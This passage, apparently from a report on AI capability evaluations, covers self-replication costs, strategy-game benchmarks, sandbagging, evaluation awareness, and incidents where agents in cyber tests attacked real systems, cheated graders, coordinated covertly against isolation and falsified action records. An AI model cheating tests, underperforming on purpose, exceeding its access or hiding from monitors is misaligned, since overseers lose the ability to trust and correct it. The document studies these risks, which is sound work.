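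That comparison makes growth look too easy. It assumes that every attempt has a fresh target with the right hardware and an easy way in, but few such targets may exist. Failed attempts also leave traces, and an agent moving enormous files should be easier to spot than the average intruder. Hintze expects that the size of today's large models alone would make their spread noticeable, although better hardware and algorithms could change this. Small models running on household devices would be harder to find, but also less capable and probably slow to spread.

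Rogue copies could rent computers instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the price of a processor that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day. A thousand copies would need roughly $9 million to $18 million a year. To earn that, they would have to run a fair-sized business, hide its owner from banks, customers and the police, and replace any source of income that investigators closed down.

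Keeping a population of copies running takes much more agentic skill than making the first copy. RepliBench touches on this in its persistence tasks, but no replication test has measured whether an agent can keep copies running for months against determined opposition. A laboratory can treat a successful copy as a warning that the agent can replicate, but it should not infer that the agent could sustain a population.

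Estimates of the overall risk remain imprecise because so little is known about the supply of suitable targets. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet* (2026) that the possibility was reasonable to consider after recent incidents involving AI agents, and that its likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

### When copying models is part of the job

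An alignment research assistant may rent computers, download open-weight models and start them many times a day. It might run ten copies of a model to compare training methods, then move the best one to a bigger machine. Replication takes these same skills, which improved a lot between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, so a developer that trained a better research assistant would probably also make it better at replicating itself, even unintentionally.

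Hardware that most software can't run on may not stop an AI model that is good at engineering from replicating. In Anthropic's experiments, a model with only nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of device, according to the Financial Express article *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. A researcher might want this same ability in an assistant that has to use whatever processors are free.

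A laboratory that believes its assistant is narrow can't learn much from a high score for installing and running models, because a machine learning specialist should do well at this, as it should at interpretability. The parts of RepliBench less related to its job are more informative. If the assistant can also earn money, get through identity checks by deception and hide from administrators, it is not narrow in any reassuring sense. If it fails all of these after a serious attempt to help it succeed, it may well be a specialist, although a person could still use it to install copies of it.

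The laboratory should also be careful about relying on the obstacles that protect other organisations. O'Reilly argues convincingly that a 100-gigabyte transfer would stand out at an ordinary company, but Air and colleagues note that such transfers are routine in machine-learning work. An extra copy of a model could look like one more experiment. The assistant may also have a computing budget and permission to read model weights, so it would not have to break in or earn money. If these permissions removed the need for three of the six steps in the earlier example, the chance of completing the remaining three would be 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 53% for all six, with no change in the assistant's ability.

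A test in which the assistant starts outside the laboratory's network, with no money or passwords, would not measure its ability to replicate using the permissions it already has. The laboratory should also test the assistant with those permissions in a sealed-off replica of the network, and measure how long an unauthorised copy runs before the staff who normally monitor the system find it and shut it down.

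## Strategic planning and strategy games

The replication tests so far have had almost no opponents. Palisade's target computers had no defenders, but a rogue agent on the open internet would have to outplan the people trying to shut it down. That takes strategic planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a distant goal while allowing for what other agents will do. Researchers usually test it with games, because a game has rivals, rules and a clear winner.

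### Three abilities that games mix

Strategic planning draws on at least three abilities: looking ahead, modelling other players, and keeping to a plan over a long period. Most games require some of each, so a win or a loss rarely shows which of these abilities an agent has.

Looking ahead means working out where a sequence of moves leads. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player who faces five matches can win by taking one, because the opponent can't clear the remaining four and the player can then take whatever is left. The player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent to do this. Larger games are harder because the possibilities multiply. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, ways to play the next four turns.

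Modelling other players is a different skill, as a well-known guessing game shows. Everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others have thought of that and guess 33, the best guess is 22. After $k$ steps of this reasoning, the guess is

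$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which shrinks towards zero. Zero is the right answer if everybody reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so too. Among ordinary people it usually loses, because most of them stop after a step or two. The winner is the player who judges correctly how far the others will go, and reasoning further than that is a mistake.

Keeping to a plan matters in games that last hundreds of turns. An agent may find a good plan on turn 10 and forget it by turn 200, or follow it long after it has stopped working. The long task suites measure a similar ability, and a game can test it without a skilled opponent.

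A few researchers have tried to test the abilities separately. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a game modelled on *Among Us*, in which crew members do jobs around a building while hidden impostors sabotage the work and kill them. The agents could use a route planner, so that poor navigation would not mask any skill at spotting impostors. In games without impostors, the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, completed about half of its jobs without the planner and all of them with it. But in games with impostors, only 29.9% of the crew's votes went to an impostor, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The agents couldn't talk, so they could judge one another only by their movements. All the models were small or medium-sized open models, and stronger ones may do better.

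In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on card games that nobody had played before. Their software generates two-player betting games, each with its own deck, rules and hidden information. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. The researchers used simulations to measure how much the best action in each game depends on later events in the deal and how much it depends on who the opponent is. The top models' lead over the weakest was 1.89 chips per game larger in the games where later events mattered most than in those where they mattered least. The lead shrank as the opponent's identity became more important. The best models seem to owe their lead more to looking ahead than to reading opponents.

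They also had models play against fixed programs, sometimes with the program's strategy written out in the instructions. Knowing the strategy improved the models' results by 0.72 chips per game. In five games simple enough to solve exactly, the researchers scored each model from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when they knew the strategy, but 0.81 and 0.71 when they had to guess it. The models had little to base a guess on, because each match was a single deal and they had no memory of earlier ones. The experiment therefore can't show how well they would learn an opponent's habits over time, which an agent hiding from a security team would need to do.

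### Cicero, a narrow strategist

Cicero is the hardest case for treating strategic skill as a sign of dangerous generality. Meta built it in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each command a European power. Before each turn, the players negotiate, often in private, and then all reveal their written orders at once. Promises are not binding, and a player can rarely advance far without help, so success depends on persuading others and judging who will keep their word.

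According to the survey *Large Language Models and Games* (2024), Cicero's developers further trained a language model on a large collection of Diplomacy conversations and taught it to write messages that fit an intended set of moves. Separate planning algorithms supplied the strategy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model's size as 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Cicero reached human-level play. The paper also cites a later analysis which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication.

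Cicero looked ahead, predicted what six other players would do and pursued its aims through a whole game of Diplomacy. It could do nothing else, such as write a program, rent a server or play a different board game. Its planning depended on knowing exactly how every set of orders would turn out, which is possible in Diplomacy because the rules specify it, but not in ordinary life. Cicero was harmless by the standard of dangerous generality, although a tester who saw only its Diplomacy results might have been alarmed.

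Systems trained for specific games still do well against much more general ones. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. One part covered three games: a bargaining game based on the prisoner's dilemma, the word game Codenames, and Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among battlefields. The winner, an eight-billion-parameter model that its team had trained on the games by trial and error, finished ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was given only instructions. Another team's network, with just 6.8 million parameters, won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games.

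Strategic skill alone therefore does not show generality, because it matters how the system acquired the skill. Cicero's developers trained it on Diplomacy, so its success was evidence of skill at Diplomacy. If the laboratory's assistant, trained only for alignment research, beat good Diplomacy players without practice, the laboratory would have strong evidence that the assistant's planning skill extended well beyond its job. To interpret a good score, a tester has to know what the system was trained on or use a game that nobody could have trained it for.

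Cicero's persuasive skill was probably narrow too. It had learned to talk about armies and borders, and the ability to persuade a rival to leave Burgundy empty might not have carried over to persuading a bank clerk to waive an identity check. A general-purpose language model can discuss banks as well as borders, so the same level of strategic skill would be much more worrying in one.

### Negotiating, bidding and bluffing

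General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy with no special training. Duffy and colleagues wrote software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. To compare models fairly, they always gave the model under test France, and let copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, play the other six powers. Each model played 20 games, which stopped in 1925 on the game's calendar if nobody had won. The score was

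$$\text{Score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(1925 - Y_{\text{win}})$$

where $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year in which France was eliminated, or 1925 if it survived. $C$ is the number of supply centres, the territories that support armies, that it held at that point. $W$ is 1 if France won and 0 otherwise. A France that survived with 12 centres would score 1,937, and one that won in 1915 with 18 centres would score 1,953.

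Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best. All the opponents were copies of one modest model, so the results can't show how well any of these models would play against people or Cicero.

The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Models often wasted turns by ordering their units to stay put. When the researchers wrote much more aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. A tester who had tried only the plain prompt would have badly underestimated the model. Negotiation also affected the comparison between models, since o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same with it, but o3 was ahead by 3.1 points without it. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory, which would mean its skill at diplomacy lowered its score.

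Simple programs make a useful comparison when no people are available. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a card game in which four players bid for animals and try to complete sets of four. A player can also challenge a rival for an animal by making a face-down offer of money cards, some of which are worth nothing. The rival must either accept the offer unseen or make a counter-offer, so a worthless offer sometimes wins a valuable animal. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three sets worth 1,250 together (3,750 points) beat two sets worth 1,800 together (3,600 points), so players have to plan a whole collection instead of chasing the most valuable cards.

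Seven inexpensive language models played 242 games against one another and against three simple programs. One program, which tracks every card it has seen and estimates how much money its rivals have left, ranked above six of the seven models. Another, which only tries to complete sets, ranked above five. Only Google's Gemini 3 Flash was clearly better than all three programs. It won 73% of its games, whereas four equally skilled players would each win 25%.

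Many of the models' mistakes were elementary. One model repeatedly challenged rivals after it had run out of money. A DeepSeek model raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody bid against it, though Müller and Müller acknowledge that it may have done so on purpose. These are failures to keep track of the game, and a few lines of ordinary code would prevent them. But the models ran at low reasoning effort with a cap on answer length, and no people played, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

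Mistakes like these can also distort a ranking, because an agent can climb the table just by playing legally while its rivals make errors. In the final round of the MindGames competition, half of the games of Secret Mafia contained at least one error, such as an attempt to protect a player who was already dead. In Secret Mafia, a hidden minority, the Mafia, tries to eliminate the villagers before they work out who it is. One team improved its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as Mafia was 88% to 96%. Villagers have to infer what others are hiding, which, as in SocialGrid, was much harder for the agents than acting on information they already had.

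### Long games and simulated businesses

Longer games test whether an agent can turn a plan into results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) had four models play Risk, a board game of world conquest. Each model had up to 90 seconds to plan each turn and another 90 seconds to carry it out. The first to control 65% of the territories won. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of 32 games. Ekne then ran another 32 games in which each model only wrote plans and a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, made all the moves.

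| Model | Wins when it planned and moved | Wins when it only planned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.5) | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 6 |

Four equal players might well produce the second set of results by chance. Ekne concludes that much of Gemini's lead came from the system as a whole and not from planning alone. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the four plan equally well, because weak execution of the moves may hide differences between the plans. Thirty-two games are also too few to detect a moderate advantage, and the OpenAI model changed between the two experiments.

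The saved plans may show a difference in persistence. Gemini's plans included the conditions for winning 58.5% of the time, compared with at most 3.1% for any other model. Once Gemini held 20 territories, all of its plans included them. Keeping track of the goal may have helped Gemini win, or it may just write plans in a different style.

Civilization, a series of computer games in which players build empires over hundreds of turns, is a harder test. For *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 307 eight-player games of Civilization V with seven language models, using software the same group introduced in *Vox Deorum* (2025). The language model sets the strategy, such as which kind of victory to pursue, which technologies to research and how aggressive the army should be, while the game's built-in AI moves the units. The opponents were other language models and the built-in AI playing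 alone, whose strategic rules enthusiasts have refined for more than a decade.

The winner of each game gives little information for rating players, so the researchers trained a network to estimate every player's chance of winning at each turn and based the ratings on those estimates. No model was consistently better than the built-in AI. The best combination, Kimi K2.5 with a second model to summarise the situation, had a rating of 1503, against 1500 for the built-in AI. The summaries raised Kimi's rating by 67 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99.

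Most models changed the type of victory they were pursuing two to six times per game, usually when they were already losing. The built-in AI changed about 20 times. Fewer changes are not clearly better, because keeping an aim may be persistence or a failure to detect that it has become hopeless. Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a scientific victory, although Chen and colleagues suspect that its real strength may lie elsewhere.

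A separate benchmark with the same name, *CivBench* (2026), has models play Civilization VI through text commands. It tested four model families in 23 complete games, too few to rank them.

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests persistence more than rivalry. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and deals with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who act against its interests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, well above what the best models earned when the benchmark came out in late 2025. That figure is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on who else is playing, although it isn't based on a person's attempt at the task.

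Results from a simulated business need checking against a real one. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation. Futurism reported that in an earlier trial, an AI running a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business failed under its management. Opus 4.6 is a newer model and might have managed the kiosk better, but its simulated profits don't show that it would have.

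### Why a rating is not a danger level

Many game tests report Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of the points that A should win against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| A's lead over B | A's expected share of the points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
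| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any prediction. A player with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the points against that opponent, whether the opponent is a world champion or a child. An agent rated 1700 among weak programs might be rated 1300 among strong ones without any change in its ability. A laboratory therefore can't decide that 1800 is dangerous the way an engineer can decide that 100 °C is too hot for a part.

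The Civilization V ratings can understate differences in strategic skill. Chen and colleagues also tested a "null" player that chose technologies and policies at random, and it was rated 1339. Under the rating formula, the built-in AI should finish ahead of it only about 72% of the time. Random choices do so well because the built-in AI still moves the null player's units competently. Good strategy can therefore raise a player's rating only a little, and a model rated 1500 may be much better at strategy than its 161-point lead over random choice suggests.

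Ratings can also differ for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) ran a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China with Claude Opus 4.6 in all seven seats. Under ordinary conditions, the state of Yan won 7 of 11 games. When Chan had the player of one weak state, Han, consult tarot cards before each turn, a different state, Qin, won 5 of 10, and Han still never won. The agents kept memories from game to game, so the games in each set were not independent trials, and the cards may have had little to do with the change. Ratings based on these wins would still show large gaps between identical models.

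In some games, a tester can measure skill without a pool of rivals. A two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, measured how far models fall short of it. If $A$ is a table of the first player's winnings, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions, the exploitability is

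$$\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j$$

Suppose two players each show a coin, and the first wins a point if the faces match and loses one otherwise. The first player shows heads 70% of the time and the second shows heads half the time. The first player can't gain by changing, so the first term is zero. But the second could win 0.4 points per round on average by always showing tails, so the exploitability is 0.4. At equilibrium, where both show heads half the time, the exploitability is zero.

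Measured against equilibrium play, the strongest models are already excellent at small games. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their 50 betting games and had ten models play against the equilibrium. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action as good as any available in 99.1% of its decisions. But the games where models differ most are too large to solve, so models can only be measured on them by playing one another.

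Even perfect play does not show that a system is dangerous. A short program could play many of the solved games perfectly and pose no threat, for the same reason that Cicero poses none.

### Whether skill at games carries over

Skill at one game seems to carry over to others. Models' rankings on Shadarevian and colleagues' 50 betting games had a correlation of 0.95 with their rankings on six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Part of this must reflect general ability, since better models tend to be better at everything. But the correlation was still 0.90 after the researchers allowed for the models' standing on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This is the best evidence so far of a strategic skill distinct from general ability. However, it comes from only ten models, and the margin of error runs from 0.34 to 1.00. All six new games also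 had two players and came from the same software.

Success at famous games is less informative, because a model may have read the solution. Nie and colleagues found that a model with nine billion parameters chose correctly in textbook games such as the prisoner's dilemma. When they gave it unfamiliar payoff tables with no name or story, it came close to equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting only its best of four attempts. Always picking the action with the least bad worst case succeeded in 72% of the two-action games. After training on games with two and three actions, the model succeeded in 61% of five-action games, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

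Researchers have much less evidence about planning outside games. Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between Diplomacy scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then known. This shows that Diplomacy measures something real, but it could be general ability. A tester who wanted to know whether game scores predict planning elsewhere would have to remove that influence. If $r_{GP}$ is the correlation between game scores and results on some practical planning task, and $r_{GA}$ and $r_{PA}$ are the correlations of each with general ability, then what remains is

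$$\frac{r_{GP} - r_{GA}\,r_{PA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{PA}^2)}}$$

With hypothetical values of 0.6 for $r_{GP}$ and 0.75 for the other two, the result is only 0.09. A correlation of 0.6 may look substantial, but in this case it would provide almost no information about strategic planning in particular.

A convincing study would use game scores alone to predict how well a range of agents do at something that is not a game, such as a month of negotiations with real suppliers or an exercise against human security staff. Its predictions would have to be better than those from an index of general ability. An experiment would provide stronger evidence if researchers trained one copy of a model on strategy games and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compared the two on the same exercise. Nie and colleagues mention a step in this direction, an earlier project called MARSHAL,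 in which training through self-play improved models at unfamiliar games and at reasoning tasks, though reasoning tasks have no opponents who adapt.

The skill probably carries over only partly. Many of these tests show the agent its legal moves, and all of them let a loser start a new game, but an agent trying to deceive its overseers would have neither advantage. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions about real-world competence from Civilization V. The same caution applies to poor results, because a model that loses at Risk with 90 seconds to think might plan very well with a day.

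Freshly generated games are the best choice for the laboratory with the supposedly narrow assistant, because the assistant cannot have memorized or practiced them. The laboratory should have it play many rounds against each of several opponents, including some experienced people, and check whether its results improve as it learns each opponent's habits. If they do, the assistant can model opponents in a field far from its training, and the laboratory would have much less reason to call it narrow.

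### Deception within the rules

Many of these games reward deception, but a model that bluffs in Cattle Trade is doing what every player has agreed to, as an honest person does at poker. Its bluffs are therefore weak evidence that it would deceive its users, though they are better evidence that it can.

In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake order from an administrator succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and changed attitudes more than twice as much. The other players were all copies of Mistral-Small, a small open model with no instructions about resisting tricks, so the experiment doesn't show that these lies would work on people.

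A model can also score poorly in a strategy game because it tends to be honest, even if it is capable of playing well. Several teams in the MindGames competition found that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as Mafia.

Vending-Bench is a less clear case. Suppliers and customers have not agreed to a game of bluff, but the instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved deceptively and sought power, that Opus 4.8 improved, and that Fable 5 regressed. Such behaviour is more worrying than a bluff at cards, though an agent could reasonably read its instructions as permission. The laboratory would learn more about its assistant's honesty from a version of the test in which deception increases profit but the instructions forbid it.

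## What a model can do, what it shows in a test and what it tends to do

Being able to deceive is different from tending to deceive, and the same distinction applies to every dangerous ability. Capability is the best a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to help it succeed. Displayed performance is how it did in a particular test. Disposition is what it tends to do without being asked.

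Testers see only how a model performs in a test, and they have to infer from that what it can do and what it tends to do. A model may score low on a task it is able to do, or score high by cheating. If it behaves well, it may be responding to signs that it is being watched.

### Scores that are too low

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and training, to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. If an agent makes a real attempt in a proportion $e$ of its runs, and succeeds with probability $p$ when it does, its score is

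$$s = e\,p$$

The score alone can't show which of the two is small. GPT-5.4's refusals in Palisade's replication test, for example, more than halved its score.

A model's safeguards can also distort a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The model's filters intercepted some requests. In Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered these instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through the programming interface that most testers used, the same requests produced a refusal. Testers had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone, which a laboratory would need to find out what the model could do, and a "practical" score, which would include refusals and substitute answers and be the one a company needs when choosing a product.

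A model might also do badly on purpose, for instance because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* reports an ambiguous case. Goodhart Labs, a research group, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do difficult arithmetic "in its head", although the tool for entering answers could also work as a calculator. The model rarely used this shortcut, but it gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs, compared with 6 of 19 when the shortcut was absent, and got fewer answers right. Goodhart Labs thinks the model was saving effort, not hiding its ability. The samples are small, but a tester who had run only the version with the shortcut would probably have underestimated the model's arithmetic.

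Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports users' accusations that Claude covertly spoiled their machine-learning work, which Anthropic denies. The evidence is anecdotal, and without a controlled comparison it is very hard to tell sabotage from ordinary error.

One useful way to check whether a low score reflects a lack of skill is to train a copy of the model briefly on correct solutions. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the skill already, because so little training is unlikely to have taught it. If the score stays low, the model more likely lacks the skill, though a model that is deliberately underperforming might resist the training too.

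The same check is useful when a developer has deliberately limited an ability. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic limited how much the 5.2 models improved at some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. A low score in those skills could be accurate for the released model, but someone might easily raise it with further training.

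### The attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The main difficulty was that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual scaffold. Elicitation was less of a problem, because OpenAI had provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold.

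METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
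| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester excludes those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

All these treatments rest on doubtful assumptions if they are meant to measure what Sol can do without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved any of those tasks legitimately, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes that those tasks were no harder for Sol than the rest, but a model gains most from cheating when it is stuck. Leaving them out also gave METR no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours,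 more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that the highest is far outside the range METR's suite can measure, since only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. The lowest follows METR's standard method, but it depends on how much cheating METR detected, and the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress at METR's latest doubling rate. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

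The 11-hour figure may be falsely reassuring to a laboratory worried about danger. When Sol met an obstacle, it looked for weaknesses in the surrounding software and used them, and an agent trying to escape supervision would need the same skill. The cheating is also evidence of what Sol tends to do, because nobody had asked for it.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may score higher than its ability warrants. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reported that Opus 4.6 had recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is an even bigger problem for tests of disposition, because the tester wants to know how the model behaves when it thinks the consequences are real.

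By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was saying it suspected it was being tested about 13% of the time in one kind of test, and it tended to behave unusually well afterwards, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

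In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security, suspicion that they were being tested appeared more often in both models' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

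More detailed figures come from the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the internal state of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The effect on behaviour is the important question, because suspicion would be harmless in a model that behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test.

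A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told that its behaviour is being measured. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the work took only a couple of days and this comparison used one environment. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task that wasn't designed as a trap, so its low rate of cheating elsewhere may partly reflect skill at recognising traps.

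Models that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed correctly what the test measured, but in only 23% when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but a laboratory still can't correct for suspicion by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse than the test results.

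### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations discovered that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real systems. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models with internet access. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations, and AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent,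 because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind.

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a real company's database. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

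The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to get around.

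### Ability and disposition in the incidents

The incidents are strong evidence of ability. The agents attacked systems that nobody had set up for the tests, and some worked for more than ten hours and changed plans when blocked. This partly answers the objection that Palisade's agents attacked only undefended targets. OpenAI's agents also reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. But people eventually stopped the attacks, and no agent had to stay hidden for months.

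The evidence about what models tend to do is harder to interpret. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 suggest why such statements are unreliable. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's output had clearly stated this only about 1% of the time. The researchers then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. Its output acknowledged that possibility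 in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. It abandoned its original route only when given an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet.

Anthropic concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign of goals beyond the exercises. OpenAI's agents are more worrying because many joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their task, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

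These cases can't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the agents' job was to break into computers and some of their tasks were impossible. AISI also remains unsure how far its agents thought they were in a fictional scenario. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts with automated tools, it found nothing else as serious as its four cases, which suggests that such behaviour is very rare.

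However, an alignment research assistant could face similar pressure outside a hacking exercise. If a laboratory asks it to reproduce a published result that was wrong, the assistant has an impossible task, a target to reach and access to the laboratory's computers.

### Is a good disposition enough?

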